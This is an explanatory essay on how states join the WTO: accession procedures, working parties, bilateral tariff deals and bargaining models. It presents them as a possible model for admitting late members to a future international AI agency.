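# Joining the WTO as a model for joining an international AI agency

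## Founders, late joiners and the idea of an AI agency

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental body that administers the common rules of world trade. It opened on 1 January 1995 and took over the system of an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments had applied since 1948. States that did not join at the start can still do so through a procedure called accession. The government applies, negotiates terms with the existing members and accepts a short treaty, the accession protocol, which makes those terms binding. Terms differ between applicants, and late joiners, which enter after the founders have set the rules, often take on obligations that the founders do not have. If some states founded an international agency for artificial intelligence and others wanted to join later, its members would also have to settle terms for late joiners,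 as WTO members have done 38 times since 1995.

The GATT began as a deal among twenty-three governments to cut tariffs on one another's goods, with some general rules against other trade barriers. They only ever applied the treaty provisionally. According to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, a chapter of its index of GATT practice, only Haiti and Liberia ever accepted the treaty definitively, and Liberia later withdrew. Provisional application suited the founders because they had to follow the general rules only as far as their existing laws allowed.

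The WTO ended that arrangement. Its agreements came mostly from the Uruguay Round negotiations of 1986 to 1994, and they extend to services and intellectual property. The WTO counts about 60 agreements and decisions, totaling 550 pages. Nearly all of them bind every member under the WTO's founding treaty, the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. GATT parties had more choice, and the WTO's *Appendix* to the index shows that dozens of them accepted none of the optional agreements concluded in 1979.

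### What a member gains

The main benefit of membership is the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member that gives a trade concession to one member must give it to all. The Hinrich Foundation (2017) uses the example of South Korea, which must charge 5 percent on mobile phones from every other WTO member if that is its regular rate. The rule has exceptions, chiefly for free-trade areas. Countries outside the WTO have no right to this treatment, so Korea could charge 5 percent or 50 percent on their phones.

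The rule also explains why existing members ask applicants for concessions. A new member immediately receives the tariff cuts that the others have exchanged since 1947, without having offered any of its own. It is therefore hard to object to asking for some concessions in return, but the rule doesn't determine how large they should be.

Members also gain a way to enforce the rules. A government that thinks another has broken them can take its complaint to a panel, and until December 2019 the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. That body no longer functions, because its members' terms ran out and governments did not fill the seats. A country that joins today therefore gets a weaker guarantee of enforcement than China did in 2001. The European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization* explains that 58 WTO members, which account for 59.5 percent of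 world trade, now use their own interim appeal arrangement. Governments still bring cases, and they filed 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

Countries still apply to join the WTO. In March 2026 it had 166 members, 38 of which had joined since 1995, and 22 accessions were under way. Members' share of world trade rose from 87 percent in 1995 to over 98 percent, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Thirty years of WTO accessions* (2025). But accession is slow, and Comoros and Timor-Leste, which joined in 2024, were the first new members since 2016.

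The effect of membership on a state's wealth is harder to establish. *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024), a study of 150 economies, estimates that those that made reforms and deeper commitments during WTO entry talks grew 1.5 percentage points faster than they otherwise would have. Among the earlier studies it reviews, Tang and Wei (2009) found faster growth only in states that had made commitments in order to join. Former colonies that had entered the GATT without making commitments showed no such gain.

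In the raw figures, the economies of states that joined after 1995 shrank by an average of 2.0 percent a year in the five years before the states applied and grew by 3.1 percent a year in the five years after. Many of these states were post-communist, and some of that jump must be recovery from the collapse of the early 1990s. Brotto and colleagues use instrumental variables and falsification tests, two statistical checks on whether a link is causal, and their estimate holds up under both. Even so, by that estimate the growth is due at least as much to the reforms as to membership, and a government could in principle make the reforms without joining. The counter-argument is that a binding commitment makes a reform harder to reverse.

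### Four routes of entry

Brotto and colleagues sort the members by the way they came in, and the demands differ sharply from group to group.

| Route | Who used it | What entry demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Founding signature of the GATT | 23 governments | Tariff cuts in exchange for those of the other founders |
| GATT Article XXVI | More than 60 former colonies and other territories | A notification, with the colonial power's terms carried over |
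| GATT Article XXXIII | More than 40 governments | Negotiated commitments, mostly on tariffs |
| WTO Article XII | 38 governments since 1995 | Commitments on tariffs and services, and wide reforms of domestic law |

Founders' terms were open only to those who signed on time. Of the 23 governments that negotiated the 1947 text, only Chile missed the 30 June 1948 deadline for signing the protocol that put it into effect. The others decided that Chile would have to use the accession clause, Article XXXIII, and it became the first government to do so, as the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession* records. Founders could also lose their place by withdrawing, as the Republic of China, Lebanon and Syria did. The People's Republic of China had to negotiate its way in under Article XII, and Syria is among the states negotiating now.

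Entry under Article XXVI required the least of new members. Once a colony controlled its own trade policy and the colonial power had declared this, it counted as a GATT party on the terms the colonial power had accepted for it. From 1963 the GATT's chief official just certified the fact. By January 1995, 63 of the 128 GATT parties had joined this way by the WTO's count, or 64 by the table in its WTO appendix. The inherited terms could be unwelcome. Cambodia, for example, chose to negotiate under Article XXXIII to avoid taking over France's tariff schedule for Indochina. A new state that was undecided could also apply the GATT de facto. It followed the substance of the rules, usually received the same treatment in return and paid no budget contribution, but it had no vote and no access to dispute settlement.

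This easy option ended with the GATT. Article XI of the WTO's founding treaty opened original membership to governments that were GATT parties on the day the treaty took effect, if they accepted the new agreements and filed schedules of commitments. Nineteen governments joined the GATT through Article XXVI in 1993 and 1994. Guinea, independent since 1958, joined on 8 December 1994, and Solomon Islands on 28 December, four days before the WTO opened.

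Twelve governments that were applying the GATT de facto missed the deadline. Six of them (Cambodia, Cape Verde, Comoros, Seychelles, Tonga and Yemen) have since joined the WTO under Article XII, and at least three more, Algeria, Equatorial Guinea and São Tomé and Príncipe, were still negotiating in March 2026. Seychelles took 19.9 years to join, the longest wait in Brotto and colleagues' data. Comoros ended a state monopoly on rice imports before joining. Cambodia had held an approved GATT protocol since 1962 but never signed it. Small former colonies and protectorates make up most of both groups, the nineteen and the twelve, so the difference in treatment owes more to timing than to differences between the states.

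### How negotiated entry became dearer

Under Article XXXIII, a government joined the GATT on terms agreed with the existing parties, who decided by a two-thirds majority. Those terms were often light for developing countries. Brotto and colleagues quote Patterson, who wrote in 1992 that many protocols required little more than "binding" existing tariffs, or promising not to raise them above a stated ceiling, and that the ceiling was frequently 50 percent or higher. The standard protocol also let entrants, like the founders, keep older laws that conflicted with the general rules.

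GATT members grew stricter with applicants well before the WTO existed. When newly independent Bangladesh applied in 1972, it offered to keep the tariff commitments that had previously applied to its territory. The members admitted it without a working party, the group of members that normally examines an applicant. Slovenia made much the same offer in 1992, after the break-up of Yugoslavia, but several delegations refused to follow the Bangladeshi precedent and insisted on a working party. Slovenia joined only in October 1994.

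New states did not always have to negotiate their entry. The Czech Republic and Slovakia, for example, joined in April 1993 without doing so. The United States stated for the record its conditions for such cases: the dissolved state must have had a high level of obligations with meaningful tariff ceilings, the new states must accept all of them, and they must not be planning policy changes that would hurt other members' trade. Existing members therefore skipped negotiations when they already had the commitments they would have asked for.

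The terms also came to cover more subjects. The WTO's account of Article XXXIII gives the protocols of Mexico (1986), El Salvador, Venezuela and Guatemala as examples of a newer type, which referred to additional commitments in the working party's report. Across such protocols, the commitments covered price controls, customs valuation, technical standards, subsidies and purchasing by state enterprises, among other things. In November 1994, weeks before the WTO replaced the GATT, the chairman of the GATT Council read out ten guiding points for accession talks. One was that "there shall be no lowering of present standards" for accession. The points were only indicative, but this one left room to raise the standards.

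Article XII of the WTO's founding treaty then copied the old formula almost word for word. A state, or a customs territory that runs its own trade policy, may accede "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". Members approve the terms by a two-thirds majority. The few optional agreements have their own rules for entry. The article does not limit what incumbents may ask for, or how long they may take to ask for it. The two-thirds vote offers an applicant little protection, because WTO members normally decide by consensus, which a single formal objection can block. According to the WTO's *Accessions* page, "all WTO members must agree on the terms".

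Since the formula barely changed, something else must explain why joining became more demanding. Part of the increase comes from the larger rulebook, which the original members also had to accept in 1995, but the rest applies only to late joiners. *The political economy of WTO accession* (Jones 2009) attributes the more legalistic procedure to the wider scope of the rules and the power to enforce them, and argues that incumbents bargain from the stronger position. As the number of completed accessions grew, new members made more commitments on rules, accepted lower tariff ceilings and waited longer. Jones takes the longer waits as a sign that incumbents were learning to demand more.

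The waiting times are weak evidence for that. Many governments applied at about the same time in the 1990s, so those that finished last would have waited longest whatever the incumbents had learned. Difficult cases also tend to finish late, which could explain some of the growth in commitments. The number of commitments is still high. Brotto and colleagues report an average of 27 for new members among the least developed countries (the states on the United Nations list of the poorest) and 46 for other new members. Trade lawyers call such a commitment "WTO-plus" when it goes beyond the general WTO agreements.

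### What an AI agency would be

An AI agency is an intergovernmental body, existing or proposed, that would set, check or enforce rules on advanced AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give one of the fuller descriptions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Their "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set international safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They cite as precedents the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. They treat access to advanced AI systems mainly as the job of a separate body, but suggest that a share in the technology could give states a reason to take part. They see how to persuade states to take part at all as one of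 the main open questions.

That question is one reason to expect late joiners, since an agency that struggles to attract members will probably start without some of them. Another is the falling cost of AI. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a state with no advanced AI to regulate when the founders meet may have some a few years later. Trade history suggests further reasons, though only by analogy. Some governments held back from the GATT because they had not settled their own trade policy, and others left and later wanted to return. A government might stay out of an AI agency for similar reasons, or because it distrusts the founders, and change its mind once the agency controls something it needs. If the founders had copied Article XII into their treaty, that government could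 not learn the terms of entry from the text.

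## How a working party examines an applicant

Article XII contains no procedure for agreeing on an applicant's terms. The WTO Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff, wrote one shortly after the WTO opened. *The accession process* (Hussain, 2008) traces this procedure to GATT practice, including the chairman's 1994 statement. The Secretariat revised its draft after consulting interested members, who agreed that no WTO body would formally endorse the text. They wanted a practical guide rather than a general policy on accession, so an applicant has little basis for holding members to it.

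The working party examines the applicant's laws and policies while individual members negotiate bilateral deals with the applicant on tariffs and services. At the same time, members with an interest in farm trade discuss subsidies in smaller meetings. The results of all these talks go into one package, which members and the applicant accept or reject as a whole.

### From the application to the first meeting

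A government applies by letter. The General Council, which is open to all members, then decides by consensus whether to create a working party, according to *WTO Accessions*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative. A single member can therefore block an application before a working party examines it.

Any WTO member may join the working party. Brotto and colleagues report that working parties have had between 17 and 62 members, and that the applicants with the largest economies had the largest working parties. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States have sat on every one, so even a very small applicant has to deal with them.

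A diplomat from one of the members chairs the working party. The chair's only formal role is to preside over meetings, but *Facilitating accessions* (Kull 2015) explains that in practice the chair works with the Secretariat to find a balance of interests that the members and the applicant can accept.

The applicant's first large task is to write a memorandum on its foreign trade regime. It describes the applicant's economic policies, how it makes and enforces laws, its rules on goods, services and intellectual property, and its trade agreements. Applicants take two years on average to submit the memorandum. A first set of written questions and replies then takes about another year, and the working party meets once members think they have enough facts to begin. Up to this point, the pace depends largely on how quickly the applicant's officials can describe their system.

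### Questions, replies and new laws

Members send written questions about the memorandum and relevant subjects it leaves out. They look for laws and practices that conflict with WTO rules. The applicant replies in writing, the two sides discuss the replies at a meeting, and members send more questions. This continues until everyone agrees on the terms.

Viet Nam answered 655 questions before its working party first met in July 1998, another 531 before the third meeting a year later, and 3,511 in all by 2006. On average, applicants answer 80 percent of their questions within five years of submitting the memorandum. But no rule limits the number of rounds of questions. Ecuador finished its answers in one year, and Kazakhstan needed 19.

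*Module 2*, Bratanov's training slides for the WTO's Accessions Division, sets out the standard agenda for meetings. Delegates review the state of the bilateral talks, examine the trade regime or the draft report, check progress on legislation and agree on next steps. To check the legislation, they use the applicant's legislative action plan, a timetable for passing the laws that WTO rules require, and read the laws and regulations themselves. The talks can stall if the applicant's parliament is slow to pass a law or refuses to.

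Applicants generally put WTO rules into effect before the working party finishes its work, according to *WTO Accessions*. They therefore bear much of the burden of reform before they have any membership rights, and with no guarantee of admission.

### The Comoros rice monopoly

The working party cannot change an applicant's laws. It can only keep asking questions, as it did with the small island state of Comoros, where the state company ONICOR had the sole right to import ordinary rice. Brotto and colleagues reproduce five exchanges about this monopoly.

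In June 2020, members asked Comoros why only one company could import rice when the country's competition law was meant to promote market forces. They added that other recent applicants had kept much milder restrictions. Comoros replied that rice was a staple food and that it wanted to keep the monopoly to secure supply, quality and stable prices.

A year later, members asked Comoros to end the monopoly before accession. They stressed that they were not asking it to privatize ONICOR or stop the company from competing. Comoros now said it was considering opening the market, and planned to study the effects and review the 1982 law behind the monopoly. Members asked for an update in May 2022 and learned that the government had requested a World Bank assessment.

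In October 2022, they repeated the demand and said that if Comoros changed the law before joining, they would work with it on a suitable date for the change to take effect. In September 2023, they asked for a timeline, and Comoros replied that a decree of 30 June had already ended the monopoly.

Members didn't get everything they wanted before Comoros joined. They also wanted to know when Comoros would replace its internal taxes with a value added tax, a change it had planned for 2026. In December 2023, Comoros said it would make the change in 2027. The working party report turned this plan into a specific commitment, which Comoros still had to meet when it became a member.

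Viet Nam's investment law has a similar history. In 2004 members asked for a timetable for ending the different treatment of foreign and domestic investors, and Viet Nam promised to send a unified law to its parliament in 2006. By April 2005 it had brought the date forward to October 2005. The law took full effect in July 2006, six months before Viet Nam joined. But members also asked Viet Nam to list in the law the sectors with special conditions for investors. Viet Nam declined because the list might change, and said it would use a decree instead.

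Brotto and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, and they acknowledge that most questions are very hard to match to later laws. The World Bank's assessment may also have helped change the Comorian government's mind. Still, the government began by defending the monopoly and gave way in steps as members repeated their request, so the accession talks probably played a large part in the decision.

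### The draft report and its commitments

As the examination advances, the Secretariat condenses the questions and replies into a factual summary. A draft working party report then replaces the summary and adds the commitments the applicant might make. Each commitment has its own paragraph, which records in a standard phrase that the working party "took note" of it.

These paragraphs vary widely in what they demand. Bratanov explains that many only oblige the applicant to follow existing WTO rules, sometimes naming the national law it must amend. Others require the applicant to give up an option the rules allow, such as a transition period. Some grant the applicant a transition period or let it depart from a rule temporarily. Others impose "WTO-plus" obligations, which go beyond existing WTO rules, for instance on privatization or on a date for joining an optional agreement. A few paragraphs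 only state facts.

A count of commitments lumps together heavy obligations, light ones and even concessions to the applicant. The commitments most often concern food safety and animal and plant health, followed by technical standards and intellectual property.

At this stage the talks are about wording, and they can stall over a single paragraph. Members may want a firm date when the applicant offers only a statement of intent, or a general ban when it offers only to change one law.

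### Approval and the consensus rule

The final package contains a decision inviting the applicant to join, the accession protocol, the working party report and two schedules, one for goods and one for services, which combine the results of the bilateral deals. The working party adopts the package "ad referendum", meaning that a higher body, either the General Council or the Ministerial Conference (the meeting of members' trade ministers), must still formally approve it.

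The applicant still has to accept the terms, usually by ratifying them at home, so a parliament can delay entry even at this point. The applicant becomes a member 30 days after the WTO receives its acceptance. The General Council approved Laos's terms in October 2012 and Tajikistan's that December, and both countries became members in 2013.

Article XII requires a two-thirds vote to admit an applicant, and a US government text on the website of the American Institute in Taiwan describes the final decision the same way. But in practice members decide by consensus, as *WTO Accessions* confirms. Any one member can therefore keep an applicant out, whereas the written rule would let 111 of the 166 members admit it against the wishes of the other 55.

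An applicant needs consensus when the General Council creates the working party, when the working party adopts the package, and when the members approve it. Because the terms form a single package, a member that objects to one paragraph holds up all the others. Every member can therefore insist on its requests, even if it trades little with the applicant. Comoros could not wait for members to lose interest in its rice imports, since any of them could have raised the matter again at the end.

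Consensus requires only that no member objects, so silence counts as agreement. This limits the incumbents' advantage, because a government that wants to block an applicant has to do so openly and may annoy other members that have already obtained what they wanted. The applicant can also reject the terms, but it then remains outside while the incumbents keep their existing rights, so a refusal usually hurts the applicant more.

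### How much scrutiny applicants face

Thirty-six governments had joined under Article XII by 2023. Brotto and colleagues calculate that these governments together answered more than 36,000 questions, passed 4,905 laws and made 1,454 commitments. That is an average of 1,019 questions, 136 laws and 40 commitments each.

The table below uses their country figures, which cover 32 of the 36 and leave out Afghanistan, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu. The averages are therefore slightly higher than those for all 36. The years are counted from application to entry, and for China they include the time it spent negotiating to join the GATT.

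| New member | Joined | Years | Questions | Meetings | Laws | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2001 | 15 | 3,029 | 38 | 441 | 82 |
| Viet Nam | 2007 | 12 | 3,511 | 14 | 184 | 70 |
| Ukraine | 2008 | 14 | 3,810 | 17 | 385 | 64 |
| Russia | 2012 | 19 | 2,566 | 31 | 529 | 163 |
| Kazakhstan | 2015 | 20 | 1,900 | 20 | 412 | 118 |
| Seychelles | 2015 | 20 | 1,043 | 7 | 287 | 40 |
| Average of 32 | | | 1,070 | 10 | 141 | 41 |

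Large economies face more questions, but small ones can also have to pass many laws. Seychelles, with about 100,000 people, passed more than Viet Nam. Applicants that joined after 2000 answered an average of 1,379 questions and passed 185 laws, against 554 questions and 68 laws for those that joined earlier. The paperwork also grew, from 1,700 pages for Bulgaria's accession in 1996 to 30,760 for Kazakhstan's.

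Applicants that answer more questions also tend to pass more laws (a correlation of 0.77) and make more commitments (0.69). But the number of questions is only a rough guide to the terms. Ukraine answered more questions than any other country in the sample but made fewer than half as many commitments as Russia. The totals also overstate the number of separate issues, because members often ask about the same issue repeatedly, as they did with Comoros.

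The figures for commitments need the most caution. A chart in Bratanov's slides gives China 168 commitments, about twice the number in the table, although both sources give the same figures for Russia, Viet Nam and Kazakhstan. This changes the ranking of the two largest late joiners, because Russia made twice as many commitments as China by the table's count but slightly fewer by the chart's.

### Ethiopia in November 2026

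Ethiopia began its accession in 2003. The talks paused for five years after the fourth working party meeting and resumed in March 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Ethiopia Aims to Conclude WTO Accession Talks by March 2026* (2025). The government wanted to join at the Ministerial Conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. It assembled a technical team from 35 federal agencies, according to Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia's WTO accession enters final stretch after two decades drift*. During 2025 the talks moved from "elements" of a draft working party report to a full draft.

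Ethiopia missed the March date. By its seventh meeting, in April, it had submitted more than 226 further replies and put 32 commitments into the draft report, according to ENA's *Ethiopia Reaffirms Readiness as WTO Accession Talks Enter Seventh Round in Geneva* (2026).

Ethiopia's working party met for the eighth time on 9 and 10 November 2026, a month after a new government took office. The trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told members that the government still gave accession the highest priority. She described membership as a "legally binding anchor for our reforms" that would guard against policy reversal. The WTO (2026) reported that Ethiopia had signed 11 of its 17 bilateral deals and that many of the others were almost concluded.

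Officials had reviewed more than 460 legal instruments by the time of Ethiopia's eighth working party meeting, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). Since April, the government had changed its rules on foreign exchange, customs and taxation. It was still working on charges that importers pay on top of tariffs, on internal and export taxes, and on intellectual property.

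After the meeting, members had until 8 December to send written questions, the Secretariat was to revise the draft report, and Ethiopia was to report on further legislation. The date of the next meeting depends on progress.

### Uzbekistan in November 2026

Uzbekistan applied in December 1994, the month before the WTO opened. Its working party met three times, and the talks then stopped for 15 years. They resumed with a fourth meeting in July 2020. In 2023 the government reorganized its side of the negotiations. It told the WTO (2023) that it had put a special representative of the president in charge, created WTO units in 20 ministries and agencies, and assigned a Justice Ministry department to check laws against WTO rules. The working party has met six more times since November 2023.

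Uzbekistan also hoped to join at the March 2026 conference. The European Union prepared a formal position in case ministers decided on its membership there, but the package was not ready. A bilateral deal still needs work after the two sides agree on the main terms. Uzbekistan and India reached that point in 2024, Trend reports, but then had to verify the details and finish the text before they could sign.

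By the thirteenth meeting, in July 2026, Uzbekistan had brought more than 190 legal acts into line with WTO rules. Members welcomed the reforms but found progress on some laws slower than expected, according to UZ24's *O‘zbekiston JSTga a’zolikni 2026-yilda yakunlashni rejalashtirmoqda*. They asked for more information on currency regulation, import procedures, investment, competition and technical barriers to trade.

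The chief negotiator, Azizbek Urunov, told the meeting that members were sending fewer questions, which he took as a sign that their concerns were fading. But by official counts, Uzbekistan answered more than 200 questions for its two meetings in 2025 (President of the Republic of Uzbekistan, *Progress of Uzbekistan’s accession to the World Trade Organization reviewed*, 2026) and more than 400 for the two in 2026 (UZA, *JSTga aʼzo böliş*, 2026). The number may have fallen from one meeting to the next, but members sent over 150 more questions after the July meeting.

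By October the two sides had agreed on nine commitment paragraphs, according to the state news agency UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). They were still negotiating the wording on state enterprises, prices, subsidies, investment measures and exclusive rights.

Farm support is one of the main obstacles. WTO rules exempt certain subsidies from members' limits if they stay below a "de minimis" share of the value of production, generally 10 percent for developing countries and 5 percent for developed ones. Uzbekistan wants the developing-country level. In July Urunov said talks on farm support with the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm exporters, were nearly finished. But according to the WTO (2026), completing the package still depended mainly on farm support and unfinished legislation when the working party's chair, Sung-yo Choi of South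 Korea, visited Tashkent from 1 to 3 November.

Most of the bilateral deals are complete, and Choi said Uzbekistan's entry had broad support. The task now, she said, was to turn that support into "concrete agreements on the remaining issues". In July she had hoped to hold the next meeting in late autumn, but by November its timing depended on progress in the talks.

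## Bilateral deals and what decides the price of entry

The working party can check an applicant's laws against the WTO agreements, but those agreements don't set a new member's tariff on tractors or wheat. Bilateral deals set those tariffs, which depend on what members request and what the applicant can refuse.

### Requests and offers

The applicant begins with two written offers. In the goods offer, it proposes a ceiling, called a bound rate, for its tariff on each product. In the services offer, it lists the sectors it would open to foreign companies and the conditions that would apply. Any member can respond with a request, such as a ceiling of 8 percent on tractors where the applicant has offered 25. The two governments meet and the applicant revises its offer, repeating this until they can sign a deal. Saudi Arabia held 365 rounds of bilateral talks over ten years but only 14 multilateral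 rounds, as Kennard notes in *The Politics of Expertise* (2017).

A deal takes effect only if the applicant joins. The 1999 agreement between the United States and China, for example, would have lapsed if China's application had failed, according to Bond, Ching and Lai's *The Role of MFN in WTO Accession* (2003).

In these deals, only the acceding country makes concessions, and the existing member gives its consent to the accession in return. On its page *WTO Accessions*, the US government states that the United States "does not make concessions" and that the acceding countries make "unilateral concessions". The reason is the most-favoured-nation rule, which already entitles a newcomer to the members' existing tariffs. A member that offered a lower tariff would have to extend it to the whole membership.

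Most members don't use this opportunity. According to the trade law centre tralac (2015), Liberia signed deals on goods with Canada, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, Thailand and the United States, but on services with only the European Union, Japan and the United States. According to *Operationalising the 2002 LDC Accession Guidelines* (2012) by the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, some large developing countries make no demands on principle, to support the applicant.

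### How the deals become one schedule

The applicant and its partners deposit their signed deals with the WTO Secretariat, which combines them into one schedule for goods and one for services. As the UN trade body UNCTAD explains, the applicant must extend the concessions unconditionally to all other members, so if several members have negotiated over the same product, the lowest tariff ceiling applies.

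Suppose three members want to sell tractors to an applicant. Member A negotiates a tariff ceiling of 15 percent, member B 12 percent and member C 8 percent. The applicant's schedule will contain only the 8 percent ceiling, which will apply to tractors from every member, including those that never raised the subject.

The effect is larger when members care about different products. In this invented case, the same three members also negotiate over wheat:

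| Ceiling in percent | Tractors | Wheat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with member A | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Deal with member B | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Deal with member C | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Merged schedule | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The merged schedule is more open than any of the deals behind it. A high tariff ceiling on tractors in one deal cannot offset a low ceiling in another, and each additional member that negotiates can only lower the final figures. A United Nations (2014) background paper on Nepal describes the country's negotiations as highly demanding and points to signs that the process would become more complex as the WTO gained members and covered more subjects.

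Real schedules contain thousands of lines. The goods schedule of Timor-Leste, published by the WTO (2024), has a column for "initial negotiating rights", which records the member that negotiated a particular tariff ceiling. The United States holds these rights on horses, for instance, while some lines, such as the one for asses, name no member. If Timor-Leste later wants to raise a ceiling, it must negotiate with the member named in that column. Some terms are very narrow. One note keeps the tariff on feed peas no higher than the tariff on the residue from soybean oil, a competing animal feed. A country that exports peas presumably asked for this.

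### Bargaining hard or waiting

In the tractor example, members A and B would have been better off not negotiating. They sent negotiators and obtained 15 and 12 percent, but then received the 8 percent that C had won for everyone. A government that expects another member to want the same thing therefore has good reason to wait, especially if it has few trade diplomats.

Kennard's figures suggest that many members leave the tariff negotiations to others. Thirty-eight members joined the working party for Tajikistan, but only 13 negotiated with it over tariffs. For Laos the figures were 66 and nine. (Brotto and colleagues put the largest working party at 62, so the two sources must count members differently.) Kennard quotes a Moroccan negotiator as saying that Morocco had never made demands on developing countries during their accessions because "industrialized countries are doing a much better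 job than we can do!" Morocco still joined nearly a third of the working parties that Kennard studied.

Waiting is risky, however, because if all the tractor exporters wait for one another, the applicant keeps its 25 percent tariff. The only large supplier of a product has to bargain for itself, since it can't expect anyone else to ask for a lower tariff on that product. Only members that negotiate get the initial negotiating rights. Applicants should therefore expect the hardest bargaining over products that one or two members dominate, and from the few governments with enough staff to follow every accession.

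### Does the merging rule hurt the applicant?

Bond and colleagues argue that the most-favoured-nation rule helps applicants, even though it means the lowest ceiling an applicant agrees to applies to every member. The applicant knows that it must give all members whatever it gives one, so it loses more with each concession and resists harder.

In their model, an applicant bargains with two members of equal size, one after the other. If either negotiation fails, the applicant stays out. Its entry would give the three countries a total gain of *Y*. In each negotiation, the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, a standard solution in bargaining theory when both sides have equal power.

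Under the most-favoured-nation rule, both members get the same gain, *X*, and the applicant keeps *Y* − 2*X*. The product *X*(*Y* − 2*X*) is largest when *X* is a quarter of *Y*, which leaves the applicant with half of *Y*.

Without the rule, the second member to negotiate splits whatever is left equally with the applicant. The first member anticipates this. If it obtains *X*₁, the applicant will finish with (*Y* − *X*₁)/2, and the product of their shares is largest when *X*₁ is half of *Y*. The first member gets half, and the second member and the applicant get a quarter each. A dollar given to the first member costs the applicant two dollars with the rule but only 50 cents without it, because the second member bears the other half, so the applicant gives in too easily when there is no rule.

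The difference grows with the number of members. With five, the applicant would still get half the total gain under the rule but only one thirty-second without it. The rule also removes the advantage of negotiating early. Bond and colleagues calculate that the applicant does better in bilateral talks with the rule than in a single negotiation with all members.

These shares measure each country's gain relative to the applicant staying out, so an applicant can receive half of the total gain and still be the only one to make concessions. The model also gives the applicant the same bargaining power as each member, even when its economy is smaller, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's view that incumbents bargain from the stronger position. The model is more useful for comparing procedures than for predicting how well a real applicant will do, and it suggests that abolishing the rule would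 leave applicants worse off.

### Why a larger market raises the price

In an ordinary round of trade negotiations, governments exchange tariff cuts, so a country that imports a great deal can ask for a great deal in return for opening its market. A WTO applicant will receive the members' existing tariffs if it joins, and it can't get lower ones by offering more. Exporters in the member countries still want access to its market, though, and the more valuable that market is, the harder they will press their governments to ask for it.

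*Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) tested this with data on 18 recent entrants. The data use six-digit customs codes, which divide goods into about 5,000 products, so Pelc could compare members' demands across products. After controlling for the tariff each country had charged on the product before joining, and for many national characteristics, Pelc found that countries with more to offer had to make larger concessions. An earlier abstract of the paper described the same pattern in terms of imports, reporting that countries and industries that relied heavily on them had to accept considerably tighter tariff ceilings.

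Terms also varied with income. Middle-income countries received the strictest terms and had to change their trade regimes most. Members showed some restraint toward the poorest applicants, which Pelc attributes to the organization's norms. The richest applicants also obtained better terms, because they had the most bargaining expertise. Pelc found this pattern using a semi-parametric method, which does not assume the shape of the relationship in advance. More democratic entrants opened their economies further overall but resisted more in their key industries.

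The finding about market value is the stronger of these results because it draws on thousands of products in each country. Income and democracy vary only between countries, and there were only 18 countries. There are also few rich entrants to study. By Kennard's count, only ten of the first 36 governments to join under Article XII had high or upper-middle incomes at the time. Their better terms may reflect expertise, as Pelc thinks, but a rich government may also find it easier to wait for a better offer.

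If Pelc is right, two applicants with identical laws and tariffs may have to make quite different concessions to join the WTO. An applicant with 50 million consumers will face more requests than one with 500,000.

### Deals as precedents

Members may also care about an accession because it affects later ones. In 2004 they dropped competition policy from the agenda of their general trade round because developing countries opposed it. Kennard points out that Seychelles nevertheless had to promise to establish a competition policy to join. After China agreed to end most of its export taxes, Ukraine, Montenegro and Tajikistan made similar commitments.

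Kennard built a model to explain why a past decision can influence negotiators even when they know self-interest may have shaped it. In the model, two committees with no members in common decide, one after the other, whether to adopt a policy. Nobody can directly observe whether the policy is good, but each committee votes after receiving a piece of evidence that is usually right. Adopting the policy requires a unanimous vote.

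Committee members are either technocrats, who want the policy only if it is good, or partisans, who oppose it whatever the evidence. No member knows which type the others are. The later committee sees the earlier committee's decision but not the votes or evidence behind it.

If the earlier committee adopted the policy, the later one can infer that the earlier committee had no partisans and had favourable evidence. A refusal is harder to interpret, since it could result from unfavourable evidence or from a single partisan, so technocrats on the later committee will give it only partial weight.

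Some invented numbers show how this "biased learning" works. Suppose that technocrats initially see a 35 percent chance that the policy is good, that the evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and that each committee has a 40 percent chance of containing a partisan. The earlier committee would refuse a good policy 58 percent of the time and a bad one 82 percent of the time, so a refusal lowers the technocrats' estimate from 35 to 28 percent. If their own evidence is favourable, it raises the estimate only to 47 percent, and they vote no. Without the earlier refusal, the same evidence would have raised it to 56 percent, and they would have voted yes.

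In this example, the earlier committee adopts a good policy 42 percent of the time and the later one 18 percent. The later committee would do better if it did not know about the earlier decision.

Kennard then lets governments choose whether to take part, which carries some burden. The model predicts that governments that care more about a subject are more likely to join at any stage. It also predicts that they are more likely to join early, while a decision can still shape later ones, provided that the burden is small enough for partisans.

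To test this, Kennard collected 30,062 questions and replies from 33 accessions and used a statistical model to sort their language into 100 topics. The analysis covers 11,097 cases in which a WTO member could have joined a working party within the next six months. Members were more likely to join when the topics resembled those of accessions they had already taken part in, and when the topics were new to WTO accessions in general. Both results held after Kennard accounted for trade ties, competing exports, political alignment, the size of diplomatic missions and members' wish to learn.

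The results are consistent with the idea that governments consider more than the current applicant. They don't show that earlier terms misled later negotiators, because Kennard measured who joined but not what they demanded or obtained. A simpler explanation for the interest in familiar topics is that diplomats who have dealt with a subject once can follow it again with less effort. Partisans in the model can only block a change, whereas incumbents in real accessions often press for new obligations.

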